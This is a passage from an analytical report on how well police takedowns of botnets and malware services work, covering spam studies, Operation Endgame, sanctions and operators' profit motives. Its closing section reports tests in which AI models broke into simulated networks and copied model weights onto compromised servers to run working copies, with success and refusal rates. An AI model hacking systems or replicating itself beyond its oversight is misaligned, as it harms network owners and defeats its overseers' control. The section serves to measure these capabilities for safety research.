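For most of the increases, the spam trap recorded only that more machines were sending spam, and those machines could have belonged to a rival botnet rather than to operators rebuilding their own. There is direct evidence of a recovery in one case, Mariposa, whose operators regained control of their network of about 600,000 machines by bribing a domain registrar (Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues, *Beheading Hydras*, 2013). The effects also differed between countries. Six weeks after the McColo disconnection,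 spam rates were up in Romania, Hungary and Russia but down in Belarus, and Edwards suggested that operators who lose bots in one region may look for new ones in another.

Other researchers cite this work as evidence that most takedowns have little effect after six weeks. Edwards stopped at six weeks because he found no later changes he could attribute to a takedown. After the Rustock takedown, spam was 20% below the expected level in the first week and still 14% below it after six weeks. Edwards's model showed a partial rebound but no further change, so some of the benefit may have lasted much longer.

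*Assessing the Aftermath* covers a different criminal market, the services that sell website-flooding attacks. On 14 December 2022 police seized 49 domain names belonging to 48 of the largest services, about half of those operating. The researchers, some of whom had helped police track the services, compared four sets of attack records covering two years. Attacks fell by 20% to 40% worldwide. NETSCOUT, a company that helps networks resist such attacks, recorded a drop from roughly 100,000 to 70,000 a week in the type these services mostly sell. In this market too, the numbers recovered within about six weeks.

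Even that may overstate what the police achieved, because attacks often decline around Christmas. Two of the four datasets show a significant fall at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, so the researchers treat their estimate as an upper limit. Police seized 13 more domains on 5 May 2023, away from the holidays, and none of the datasets shows a significant effect.

### Whether the method matters

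The two largest lasting reductions in Edwards' table followed the takedowns of Bredolab and Rustock, both of which involved physically seizing servers. This is suggestive, but there are only two cases, and worldwide spam began a long decline in December 2010, between the two seizures. Edwards linked the decline to better spam filters and, later, to stricter Visa rules that made it harder for spammers to take card payments. He concluded that such measures probably reduced spam more than takedowns did.

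Ife and colleagues found a similar pattern in malware downloads. They used records of 81.5 million downloads by 12 million users of Symantec's security software, sampled one day a week from October 2015 to September 2016. They followed three kinds of malware that police had acted against, directly or indirectly, that autumn.

The first was Dridex, a program for stealing from bank accounts. From 9 October to 8 December 2015, police redirected its bots to a sinkhole and tried to clean them. The number of servers delivering Dridex grew throughout those 60 days, peaked around the end of February 2016, and then declined for months. The servers were in as many as 35 countries, and the growth was most noticeable in the United States, whose authorities were leading the operation.

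Ife and colleagues thought the operators might have been retaliating, or moving their business before they lost it. Police had arrested one of the operators in August, so the others had reason to expect more trouble. But the sinkhole may have targeted the servers that controlled the bots, while Symantec recorded the servers that delivered the malware. If so, the operators could have lost many bots without any sign of it in the data. There is also little earlier data to compare the growth with, because the records start on 1 October and only two weekly samples come from before the sinkhole. Dridex may already have been growing by then.

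Dorkbot, a worm that also installed other malware, lost servers to a seizure and a sinkhole around 3 December 2015. Its network activity dropped sharply but soon recovered, and the number of downloads hardly changed. The takedown may not have caused the drop, because Dorkbot's activity peaked about every 12 weeks throughout the year and its operators had begun moving between servers before the police acted.

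Upatre was a loader best known for delivering Dyre, the bank-fraud program that preceded TrickBot. Russian police raided Dyre's operators in Moscow around 18 November 2015. Upatre downloads had peaked just before the raid, then fell steeply until late December. In mid-April 2016, Upatre's operators switched from delivering the malware mainly through well-known email services to using a file-hosting site and Russian domain names that a program had apparently generated. On 28 April alone, the researchers counted 139 such names built to the same pattern.

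This looks like adaptation, although it came five months after the raid. It is also unclear why arresting Dyre's operators would have stopped Upatre, since Upatre delivered Dyre, not the reverse. Perhaps the same people ran both, or the two shared servers. Ife and colleagues wrote that they could only speculate about causes, because they knew few details of what the police had done. They also had to group files by malware family, even though several independent gangs can use the same family.

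Server activity fell sharply after both operations that involved seizures, but not after the sinkhole used without one. That agrees with Edwards, but the two studies together cover only a handful of seizures. Police may also choose to seize servers when they already know a botnet well, and that knowledge could explain the better results.

Some takedowns fail because defenders close one route to the bots and leave another open. Suppose Heron, the invented botnet from earlier, normally finds its command server through ten domain names but can also generate backup names each day. Police redirect all ten names to a sinkhole. After a few hours without a valid answer, the bots try that day's generated names, find the one the operators have registered and receive a new list of servers. The police have interrupted the botnet for only those few hours and have shown the operators which names the police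 knew about.

Nadji and colleagues used malware from 45 botnets active in April 2013 to test how common such backups were. They ran each sample for a set time and again for twice as long, faking a takedown by either answering that a domain name no longer existed or breaking the connection. If a sample kept trying new addresses for as long as it ran, it was probably generating domain names or searching for other bots. The test was right 97% of the time on samples whose behaviour they already knew.

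Only three of the 45 botnets had a backup of this open-ended kind. Two generated domain names and one was peer-to-peer. Another 17 had a fixed list of extra domain names, which defenders could find and block along with the main ones, and 25 had no backup. The researchers concluded that defenders could probably disable 42 of the 45 through domain names alone.

That sounds far more hopeful than Edwards' results, but it answers a narrower question. Nadji and colleagues were predicting whether operators could repair a botnet by reaching their old bots. They did not test whether the same people would build a new one. In addition, a takedown through domain names works only if defenders find all the names, and in practice they often don't. To measure this, the researchers compared the names that defenders had targeted with a wider set connected to the same servers:

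improvement ratio = median daily lookups of the wider set ÷ median daily lookups of the targeted names

A ratio near 1 means that defenders missed little. The ratio for the Kelihos takedown of September 2011 was 0.9, based on domain names with known links to malware. The ratio was 13.8 for Microsoft's September 2012 action against 3322.org, a Chinese domain provider whose customers included many criminals. In that case, computers were looking up malware-linked names almost 14 times as often as the names Microsoft had redirected.

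Lookups of the domain names targeted in the Kelihos takedown stopped the same day, so by that measure it went well. In Edwards' data, however, spam was 31.6% above the expected level six weeks later. Edwards dates the takedown to 17 September, nine days earlier than the court papers do, so his first-week figure probably describes the week before the takedown. According to CrowdStrike's history of the botnet, the operators soon rebuilt it. Nadji and colleagues found that the old malware contained a peer-to-peer backup, which may have helped the operators do so.

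### What operators and customers do next

The study of attack-for-hire websites is unusual because it follows both the sellers and their customers. Of the 48 services that police seized in December 2022, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. Most used nearly the same name with a different ending, such as .net instead of .com. Their operators deleted logs, asked customers to register again and extended subscriptions to make up for the downtime. After a second wave of seizures, all 11 services returned, with a median delay of 42 hours. But the median time from registering a new domain to being back online fell from eight hours to two.

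However, nine of the 11 had already come back after the first seizure, so most of their operators had shown that they could recover and wanted to. The 100% return rate in this group is therefore weak evidence about operators in general.

Many customers did not follow the services to their revived sites, which received 80% to 90% fewer visits than the originals. Messages on the services' Telegram channels fell from about 1,000 a week to 300 over two months. On a popular hacking forum, people talked more about the risk of arrest and now seldom claimed that the services were legal. Britain's National Crime Agency had contributed to this change by running fake services that warned people who signed up. Of the 23 operators who stayed away, two announced that they were giving up and advertised their source code or looked for freelance programming work, while the rest left without an announcement.

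Attacks recovered anyway. The two largest services, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that such sites reported, survived both waves, and small new services appeared. *Assessing the Aftermath* describes a takedown that removed nearly half of its targets and drove away most of the others' visitors, but had little effect on the number of victims after six weeks.

Botnet operators would find it harder to return this fast. Police had seized the attack-for-hire sites' domain names but often not the machines behind them, so a site mainly needed a new domain name and a way to tell its customers. Emotet's operators had lost their bots and servers, and took ten months to return.

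Ransomware groups depend more on their reputation. *What To Do Against Ransomware?*, by Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, found only limited rebranding after police action against them, and recommended frequent small interventions instead of a single large one. The evidence from attack-for-hire services gives that advice mixed support. Repeated action seems to have worn down some operators and customers, but the second wave of takedowns had no measurable effect on attacks. Researchers studying these services suggested that it may have faced a smaller, more committed group, which would take many more waves to disperse.

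### GameOver Zeus

GameOver Zeus is the best-known botnet to have stayed down while its alleged leader remained free. It stole bank passwords and delivered Cryptolocker, one of the first big ransomware programs. When police acted against it at the end of May 2014, it had between 500,000 and a million infected computers, and the FBI blamed it for more than $100 million in losses.

The botnet was also hard to attack because it was peer-to-peer and had generated domain names as a backup, so defenders had to block both routes at once. Researchers isolated the bots with false lists of neighbours, the method used against Kelihos, while a US court ordered registries to redirect the backup names. Police in several countries seized servers, including those that Cryptolocker needed to encrypt new victims' files. Six weeks later, the US Justice Department reported that the operators had lost control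 of nearly all the active bots. Only about a third of the infected computers had been cleaned by then, so the operation held because the bots were isolated, much as Conficker's were.

US prosecutors charged a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, with running the botnet, and the State Department later offered $3 million for information leading to his arrest. There has been no prominent report of an arrest.

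Somebody tried to rebuild the botnet in July 2014, using spam emails to spread a new version. It had no peer-to-peer network and relied on generated domain names alone, which made it easier to count because researchers could work out the names in advance and register some themselves. Over three weeks that month, the security firm Arbor Networks saw about 12,000 infected addresses, perhaps 1% or 2% of the old botnet. The new version never became a major threat.

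The wider trade recovered much better. Dyre and Dridex both appeared in 2014 and took over much of the bank fraud, so a bank looking only at its losses might not have noticed that the takedown had held. Other ransomware replaced Cryptolocker. There was also some overlap in the people involved. In 2019 US prosecutors charged Dridex's alleged leader over both Dridex and an earlier version of Zeus.

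The operators could not repair GameOver Zeus because the takedown had closed both routes. That does not explain why the rebuilt version stayed small, since Emotet's operators had also lost almost everything and did considerably better.

Rustock, once one of the world's largest sources of spam, is a second example. In March 2011 Microsoft and US marshals removed its servers from American hosting companies, and the botnet did not return. Microsoft offered $250,000 for information about the operators, but they were never publicly brought to trial. Few people outside the security industry remember Rustock, whereas most histories of cybercrime include Emotet's return.

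### Whether there is a rate of return

That difference in attention can badly distort a count. Suppose 20 of 100 botnets return after takedowns, and researchers write detailed accounts of 90% of the returns but only 30% of the botnets that stay away. A reader would find 18 returns and 24 lasting takedowns, and conclude that 43% of botnets come back when the true figure is 20%. The bias can also run the other way, because police announce their successes on the day, while a small revival a year later may go unreported.

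The choice of targets introduces another bias. Ife and colleagues pointed out that the botnets police attack differ from those they leave alone. The targets are probably larger, older and better run, which could make them more likely to return than an average botnet. And if police tend to act when a botnet is most active, its activity will often fall afterwards even if the takedown has no effect. Upatre, for example, was at its peak in the week of the Dyre raid.

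How often takedowns hold also depends on what counts as a return. Edwards' table lists Waledac as one of three lasting successes because spam was still 3.5% below expectation six weeks after the March 2010 takedown. By the end of that year, Waledac's operators had launched a new botnet, Kelihos. If a new botnet from the same people counts as a return, the Waledac takedown failed. GameOver Zeus also returned by that rule, in July 2014, although the new version infected hardly anyone. Qakbot is harder to classify because its alleged leader went on collecting ransoms without a large botnet. A useful count would report repair, rebuilding and substitution separately, and give the size of whatever came back.

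The length of time studied matters just as much. Nadji and colleagues looked at two weeks around each takedown and Edwards at six weeks after it. The Emotet takedown would have looked like a success over either period, and even after nine months. Studying a longer period makes it possible to detect later returns, but more of the change then has other causes. A fair comparison would set a period in advance, such as two years, and apply it to every takedown on a list drawn up before anyone knew the results.

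No study gives a good estimate of what would have happened without the takedown. Botnets also shrink because software companies fix flaws, operators lose interest or rivals take their machines. Emotet went quiet for five months in 2020 without any police action. Comparing botnets that police attacked with similar ones they left alone is unreliable, because the two groups affect each other. If a loader's customers move to a competitor after a takedown, the competitor grows, and the comparison makes the takedown look more effective than it was. Edwards and the attack-for-hire researchers used past trends instead, which works only if nothing else important changed at the same time.

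Recent monitoring has not settled how often takedowns hold. For the second half of 2025, Spamhaus reported a lasting decline in some command servers after police action, but Latrodectus, a loader that police had also targeted, resurfaced. Spamhaus repeated an old industry saying that takedowns without arrests only produce smarter criminals, though Rustock and GameOver Zeus are exceptions.

The studies therefore don't support a general rate at which botnets return. The closest figure, 25 of 48, is for websites that were cheap to replace. Edwards found lasting reductions in 3 of 12 cases, but these were reductions in spam and don't show whether particular botnets survived. Even if those 12 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere from 9% to 53%. The studies do support the weaker claim that most takedowns whose effects on spam or attacks were measured brought a few weeks'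 relief at best, while a minority did lasting damage to their target. A forecast for a particular botnet has to be based on what its operators still have after the takedown.

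## What limits the operators: arrest, exposure, money and trust

The operators of TrickBot, Emotet and Qakbot could carry on after the takedowns because they still had their skills and customers. Police have responded by targeting the people and the market as well as the machines. Their largest effort is Operation Endgame, a series of joint actions, mostly by European and North American forces, that began in May 2024.

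Loaders suit this approach because they need so much human work. Krebs on Security (2024) explains that the most popular ones had become separate businesses, so arresting the few people who ran one could interrupt many customers' crimes. Earlier operations had often slowed after the first raid, when police and security companies stopped coordinating. Endgame's website promised from the first day that more actions would follow.

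### Operation Endgame since 2024

DW's *Europol hits malware network in major cybercrime operation* reports that in May 2024 Europol, the EU's police agency, described the aim of Operation Endgame as arresting the most important suspects, taking down servers and freezing illegal earnings. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) explains that the operation targets malware that gives criminals their first way into a victim's computer, because removing it could disrupt everyone who buys that access.

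| Round | Main malware | Servers and domains | People and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | IcedID, SmokeLoader, SystemBC, Pikabot, Bumblebee, TrickBot | More than 100 servers, more than 2,000 domains | Four arrests, eight fugitives named |
| May 2025 | DanaBot, Qakbot, TrickBot, Bumblebee, Latrodectus, HijackLoader, WarmCookie | About 300 servers, 650 domains | 37 suspects identified, 20 arrest warrants, €3.5 million seized |
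| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | 1,025 servers, 20 domains | One arrest |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, StealC, Amadey | 326 servers, 142 domains | Access to €41 million in cryptocurrency restricted |
| November 2026 | Gootloader, CastleRAT, StealC | 235 servers, 257 domains | No arrests, charges or cryptocurrency seizures |

Bumblebee and TrickBot appear in both of the first two rounds. Europol's *Operation ENDGAME strikes again* (2025) says the second round targeted new variants and successor groups that had emerged since the first, so the police did not regard the first round as final.

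Later rounds also targeted programs that steal passwords or let an intruder control a PC remotely. One of the June 2026 targets, SocGholish, spread through fake browser updates on hacked websites. Palmer (2026), in *Operation Endgame Disrupts Network Linked to Major Ransomware Gang*, reports that it was removed from 15,000 sites and links it to Evil Corp, the group behind Dridex.

*European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year* (Martin, 2026) reports that German investigators traced StealC's rebuilt network to Virtualine, a hosting company that was known for sheltering criminal customers and that the FBI had seized in October. Many of the 102 servers taken down since June were therefore probably replacements rather than leftovers. A Dutch police statement, *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (Politie, 2026), adds that officers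 had watched continuously for new StealC servers since the first operation and took down 80 of the 102 themselves.

A senior German police officer, Carsten Meywirth, argued that criminals who rebuild leave new leads for investigators. The StealC case supports this, but its operators were apparently active again for part of the five months between the two operations.

### Arrest stops at the Russian border

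An arrest may produce evidence against the suspect's colleagues. It also restricts suspects who are still free, because anyone wanted abroad risks arrest by travelling. US authorities arrested Alla Witte, a Latvian programmer for TrickBot, in Miami in February 2021. Later that year South Korea extradited Vladimir Dunaev, a Russian who had also worked on TrickBot. American courts sentenced Witte to two years and eight months in prison and Dunaev to five years and four months.

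Endgame's arrests also took place outside Russia. Police arrested one suspect in Armenia and three in Ukraine in the first round. Eurojust's *Authorities continue to protect citizens from cybercriminals during major malware operation* (2025) reports the arrest of the main VenomRAT suspect in Greece.

Most of the suspects from May 2025 are Russian nationals, according to GNA's *Arrest warrants issued for 20 suspects in global cybercrime crackdown* (2025), and Russia does not extradite its citizens. German police named one of them, Vitaly Kovalev, as "Stern", TrickBot's leader. PYMNTS's *Hacking Ringleader 'Stern' Identified by Law Enforcement* notes that he is in Russia, which protects him from extradition. An arrest warrant for someone like Kovalev, or Qakbot's alleged leader, Rustam Gallyamov, mainly limits where he can travel.

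Russia does not protect its cybercriminals unconditionally. Its police raided Dyre's operators in 2015, and in January 2022 its security service detained 14 alleged members of the REvil ransomware gang at the request of the United States. Operators therefore have a reason to stay useful to the state, or at least to avoid annoying it. The developers of the DanaBot botnet seem to do so. ZeroFox's *New DanaBot Malware Variant Emerges After Takedown* (2025) cites an American assessment that they often carry out attacks in support of Russian interests, although they are not part of the government's own espionage operation. We can only guess whether they get protection in return.

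### Names, sanctions and mistaken identities

Police can publish the names of operators they cannot arrest. In February 2024 British and American authorities took over the website that LockBit, a ransomware gang, used to threaten its victims. They kept the site's design, including a countdown timer, and eventually used the site to reveal personal details of the gang's alleged leader. Krebs on Security describes such "mind games" as a response to suspects whom police cannot reach. A named operator has to worry about robbery, blackmail and officials who want a share, and colleagues may decide he is too dangerous to work with.

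The United States and Britain had already named and sanctioned seven alleged TrickBot members in February 2023, and added 11 more that September. Kovalev was among the first seven, but investigators then regarded him as a senior figure and not yet as the leader, according to SecurityWeek's *Alleged Conti, TrickBot Gang Leader Unmasked*. In May 2024 Germany published the names and photographs of eight more suspects. SecurityWeek reports that two of them presumably disguised TrickBot's code and that one of the two also maintained the group's private network. A year later, German police issued wanted notices for 18 alleged members of the TrickBot and Qakbot groups, according to heise online's *Operation Endgame 2.0*.

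The police know less about who runs Emotet. In June 2024 the Endgame agencies released a video to ask for information about its alleged head, "Odd", including who he was working with and what his "current product" was, so they evidently thought he was still active. They have not published his real name. A news story copied by Vulners lists Veron, the name Cofense had connected to Emotet's main operator, among his other nicknames.

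Sanctions are unlikely to reach money held in Russia, and they work mainly by making victims afraid to pay. An American company that pays a ransom may break the law if the money goes to a sanctioned person, and so may an insurer or negotiator who helps it. Operators respond by hiding who they are. After the United States sanctioned Evil Corp in 2019, the group renamed its ransomware several times. Mandiant later linked the group to attacks that used LockBit, ransomware that many gangs rented, and thought the group chose it to try to avoid the sanctions.

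Investigators can also link a person to the wrong nickname. In February 2023 the US Treasury listed "Bentley" as one of Kovalev's aliases. That September it listed the same alias for another man, Maksim Galochkin, and in 2025 German police identified Kovalev as Stern. But in the leaked Conti chats, Stern and Bentley talk to each other. Several people may have used one nickname, or the first identification may have been wrong. Either way, naming someone is a weaker sanction if colleagues can tell that the police are partly guessing.

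### DanaBot and Lumma

Two rented programs that lost infrastructure in the same month, May 2025, met different kinds of pressure afterwards.

DanaBot appeared in 2018 as a program for stealing from bank accounts and later also delivered other malware. Team Cymru's *Inside DanaBot’s Infrastructure* gives an average of 150 active command servers a day before the takedown and about 1,000 new victims a day in more than 40 countries. ZeroFox attributes all 300 servers and 650 domains seized in the month of the takedown to DanaBot, but Eurojust's figures cover seven kinds of malware. American prosecutors also charged 16 defendants, according to BornCity's *Operations Endgame, DanaBot-Net and Raptor disrupt infrastructure for ransomware attacks and more*.

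DanaBot was then not seen for six months. *New Danabot Windows version appears in the threat landscape after May disruption* (Paganini, 2025) reports that Zscaler found a new Windows version, number 669, that November, along with its command servers and cryptocurrency wallets that the operators were using. Some of the servers had dark web addresses, which made them harder for police to locate. The operators had rebuilt with new code and new servers, but there is no prominent count of the computers they infected. By early December 2026, there had also been no prominent report of DanaBot activity that year, so the new version may have stayed small.

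Lumma is a rented password stealer rather than a classic botnet. Customers spread it themselves and use it to copy passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets from victims' PCs. In May 2025 Microsoft, working with police in several countries, seized or blocked about 2,300 of its domains. Microsoft had found more than 394,000 infected Windows computers in the previous two months. Lumma's operators recovered within weeks. One reason may be that a password stealer can finish its work soon after it starts running, so its makers lose little when they lose contact with old victims. To recover, they mainly need new servers and customers who are still willing to pay.

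Lumma's customers lost confidence a few months later. Between late August and early October 2025, someone published names, passport numbers and bank details that supposedly belonged to five people behind Lumma. Trend Micro suspected that a rival or an insider was behind the leak. The group also appears to have lost control of its Telegram accounts in September, which made it hard for customers to know whom they were dealing with. Trend Micro saw Lumma's activity fall while customers moved to two competitors, Vidar and StealC. Activity rose again from late October. In February 2026 the security firm Bitdefender described a new surge, with much of the malware delivered by a loader called CastleLoader.

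The seizure of 2,300 domains set Lumma back a few weeks, while the exposure of its alleged staff set it back about two months. This suggests that distrust did more damage than the loss of domains, although the stolen Telegram accounts may have contributed as much to the second setback as the published names. DanaBot was gone for longer, but it lost servers and faced criminal charges in the same week, so nobody can separate the two effects.

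DanaBot's operators kept their program's name, while Evil Corp repeatedly renamed its ransomware. A familiar name attracts customers who remember a reliable product, but if it is linked to a sanctioned group, it can deter victims from paying because sanctions forbid it. A new name cannot fully solve this problem for operators who depend on both customers and victims.

### Savings, customers and skilled staff

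By May 2025, police had seized €21.2 million in cryptocurrency during Endgame. But Europol calculated that a single suspect had earned at least €69 million by renting out infrastructure used to deploy ransomware. A tenth of that would cover more than 25 years of infrastructure at the $21,000 a month that Emotet's operators reportedly spent.

Savings on this scale are useful only if their owner can spend them. Europol was watching the suspect's transactions and already had legal permission to seize the money in a future operation, so each transfer to an exchange might alert the police. The €41 million that investigators restricted in June 2026 may be a larger blow than all the earlier seizures combined, though restricting access is not the same as confiscation. Operators can respond by spreading their money over more wallets or cashing it out sooner. They can also earn more, as Qakbot's operators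 allegedly did.

Police try to weaken customers' trust in a supplier by showing that it cannot keep their identities secret. In the first round of Operation Endgame, police seized a database of people who had paid to install malware through SmokeLoader, a service run by someone called "Superstar". ITPro's *Seized database helps Europol snare botnet customers in ‘Operation Endgame’ follow-up sting* reports that in 2025 police used the database to find customers, searched their homes and arrested some. Others received only a visit and a warning.

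Suppose one such customer had paid to have SmokeLoader install a password stealer on 5,000 computers. He used a nickname and never met Superstar, but the database may hold his contact details, records of his payments and the file he supplied. Police can now arrest him for a purchase he made a year or more earlier. The next time he rents a loader, he has to consider what records its owner keeps, and the owner has to wonder whether the customer is now working for the police.

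In November 2025 police contacted users of the malware services and asked them for information, according to Piracy Monitor's *Operation Endgame*. heise online's *Operation Endgame 3* describes an AI-made video on the operation's website that mocked the people behind Rhadamanthys, a password stealer. Public ridicule can hurt a criminal service because it has no contracts or courts to enforce its promises and depends heavily on its reputation. Customers can respond by changing suppliers, as many users of attack-for-hire websites apparently did. This harms the old service but doesn't make its customers give up crime.

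Skilled people are harder to replace than servers. The TrickBot group at times had more than 100 members, according to German police, and relied on specialists who could disguise code or run its network. A new recruit needs time to learn an old program, and an experienced programmer may prefer a legal job once police publish colleagues' photographs. Conti's large personnel department and high turnover suggest that it could still find ordinary staff, though perhaps not replacements for its best developers.

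Small groups can buy skills they lack from specialist services, so police have begun to close those services too. *DOJ* (Greig, 2026) lists four websites that US authorities and their partners shut down in 2025, including AVCheck, where criminals could test malware against real antivirus programs. Losing such a site hurts a group without its own testers much more than it would have hurt TrickBot's or Qakbot's operators, who ran these tests on their own computers.

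### When one group's loss is another's gain

The same pressure can ruin a supplier without reducing crime. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) found that Vidar filled gaps left by the disruptions to Lumma, and that new loaders such as CastleLoader appeared. Bitdefender's findings suggest that CastleLoader then helped bring Lumma back, in which case a new supplier strengthened one that police had already disrupted.

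StealC, another rival that gained customers from Lumma in 2025, was attacked twice by police in 2026. If police keep targeting whichever suppliers customers move to, those customers could eventually have fewer good choices. Police would have to keep doing this permanently, because each takedown makes the remaining suppliers more profitable.

Measures of the whole trade do not show a clear trend. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that ransom payments fell by about 35% in 2024, to a little over $800 million. That year included the first round of Endgame and the action against LockBit, but more victims were refusing to pay, so the takedowns explain only part of the fall. In the first half of 2026, attackers were exploiting 215 software flaws, 34% more than a year before, according to Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026). That count includes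 attacks by governments and does not measure losses, but it suggests that intruders had plenty of ways into networks that did not depend on the loaders Endgame targeted.

### Profit as a limit on harm

The operators of TrickBot, Emotet and Qakbot controlled hundreds of thousands of computers and could have wiped them all. A loader can run any program on an infected PC, and a program that deletes files is simple to write. The operators never wiped computers on a large scale, and defenders were not the reason, since the operators could send orders to every bot still in contact until a takedown cut them off.

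Botnet operators had a financial reason to keep the infected machines working. If the invented botnet Heron has 100,000 PCs in the countries where installations cost the most, then at the 2011 prices reported earlier its operators could earn $10,000 to $18,000 each time a customer paid to install a program on all of them. One such customer a month would bring in $120,000 to $216,000 a year. Erasing the PCs would end this income and earn nothing. Even a fault that only slowed the PCs down might lead their owners to remove the malware.

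For a small number of victims, ransomware is worth far more to operators than continued access to the PCs, because a single company may pay millions of dollars. Gootloader shows how selective this business can be. According to the US Department of Justice, the malware has infected at least 25,000 computers worldwide since 2018, and attackers used it against at least 44 American ransomware victims, who lost about $28.8 million. That is one known American victim for roughly every 570 infected computers, with an average loss of about $650,000. The count leaves out victims in other countries, and one company can have many infected PCs, so the true proportion of owners attacked with ransomware was higher.

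Ransomware gangs need some restraint, because future victims would have little reason to pay for a decryption key if earlier victims never got their files back. The gangs therefore had to provide decryption programs that usually worked, and some ran help desks.

Fear of a strong response limited the operators' choice of targets. Many Russian-speaking groups write their malware to stop running on computers with a Russian keyboard or language setting, because attacking Russians would invite arrest by the one police force that can easily reach them. In May 2021, an attack by customers of the DarkSide ransomware gang led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major American fuel pipeline for several days. DarkSide said it wanted to make money, not cause problems for society, and promised to check its customers' targets in future. The American authorities soon recovered about half of the $4.4 million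 ransom, and the gang said it was closing.

Restraint and defence sometimes overlap. DarkSide, for example, avoided some targets partly because attacking them would provoke a government. The labour involved also limited the harm, since people had to break into each company's network and negotiate each ransom. Better backups and faster detection reduced the damage from individual attacks. But none of these would have prevented an operator from sending a destructive file to every bot at once. The operators' own interests probably protected victims from that worst case more than any defence did.

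In June 2017 Russian military hackers who were not seeking profit released NotPetya, which looked like ransomware but left victims with no working way to recover their files. It spread by itself through company networks, and the White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. The TrickBot group, by comparison, stole hundreds of millions of dollars over about six years, according to an article reposted by OpenText Cybersecurity. NotPetya's ability to spread explains part of the gap, and stolen money is a poor measure of a victim's losses. Even so, the hackers had no income to protect by keeping computers usable.

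The profit motive also allowed a great deal of harm. In May 2021 Conti attacked Ireland's public health service, forcing hospitals across the country to cancel appointments and work on paper. Six days later Conti gave the service a decryption key without payment but still threatened to publish patients' data. Restoring nearly all the systems took about four months, and might have taken longer without the key.

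Pressure from defenders may even weaken operators' restraint, because an operator who expects to lose a botnet has less reason to keep the infected computers in good condition. The TrickBot group's plan to attack American hospitals during the 2020 takedown may be an example. But hospitals were also attractive targets because they had to keep running, so the plan doesn't prove that the group was retaliating.

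## How much of an operator's work AI systems can do

Arrest, exposure and lost trust limit botnets because people run them. These operators break into networks, copy malware to new machines, obtain servers and money, notice countermeasures, rewrite code and plan over months. AI systems can now do parts of most of these tasks.

AI can be an operator's tool, as when a person chooses the victims and has a language model write the code. It would be the operator if it made the choices itself and kept going without a person. Nearly all the evidence from real crimes shows people using AI as a tool, and most of the evidence of AI working alone comes from tests.

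### Breaking into networks

AI systems have advanced furthest at gaining access. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run without human help. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that it finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

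In April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

The test conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the models' safeguards against hacking were off, so the results do not reflect what the public versions will do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. AISI's earlier simulations also began with access to the network already gained, so they left out the work of tricking an employee, which took up much of the effort of running Emotet and Qakbot.

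Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports another test, which used real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges in finding and exploiting unknown flaws, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top difficulty class.

Criminals have begun to use AI for the same purpose. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes several criminal groups that planned to attack many systems at once through a flaw unknown to the software's makers. Google had high confidence that the groups used an AI model to find and exploit the flaw, partly because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Google alerted the software's makers and may have stopped the attack before it began. The flaw was of limited use because an intruder still needed a valid password.

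In the earlier model of growth and removal, operators restore b, the rate of infection, by finding a new way into computers. Emotet's operators apparently failed to find one after Microsoft blocked macros, so an AI that could reliably find them would have helped more than cheap servers. But defenders also use AI to find flaws. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of many servers' operating systems, fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. Officials expected attacks to increase but had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

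### Copying to a new machine

A language model is much harder to copy than a loader. A working copy needs the model's weights (the numbers produced by training) and the software that runs the model and connects it to tools. The machine it is copied to also needs powerful graphics chips, or GPUs.

AISI's RepliBench (2025) divides this work into 20 groups of tasks in four areas: obtaining the weights, obtaining computing power, setting up a copy, and keeping it running. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. The leading models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to set up copies and keep them running. AISI described the tasks as simplified and thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

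Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 task groups. This score is generous because it measures the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. A model that succeeds only 7% of the time would score above 50%, because 1 − 0.93¹⁰ is about 52%. RepliBench also scores each task separately, but a model with a 60% chance at each of four steps would complete all four only 13% of the time.

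Air and colleagues at the AI safety group Palisade Research tested the whole process at once. They told a model to break into a named server, find its login details and install a working copy of a model there. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests. The targets were deliberately weak. Each had one simple flaw and no defences, and stored login details that real web applications rarely expose.

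The Qwen models in the experiment could copy themselves because they are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights. The Claude and GPT models could not reach their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen instead.

| Model | Model it copied | Took full control of server | Working copy, excluding refusals | Working copy, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 64% | 19% | 7% |
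| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 81% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 58% | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen | 100% | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 97% | 81% | 72% |

The figures for taking control also exclude refusals. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, and it produced a working copy in 33% of the runs in which it cooperated.

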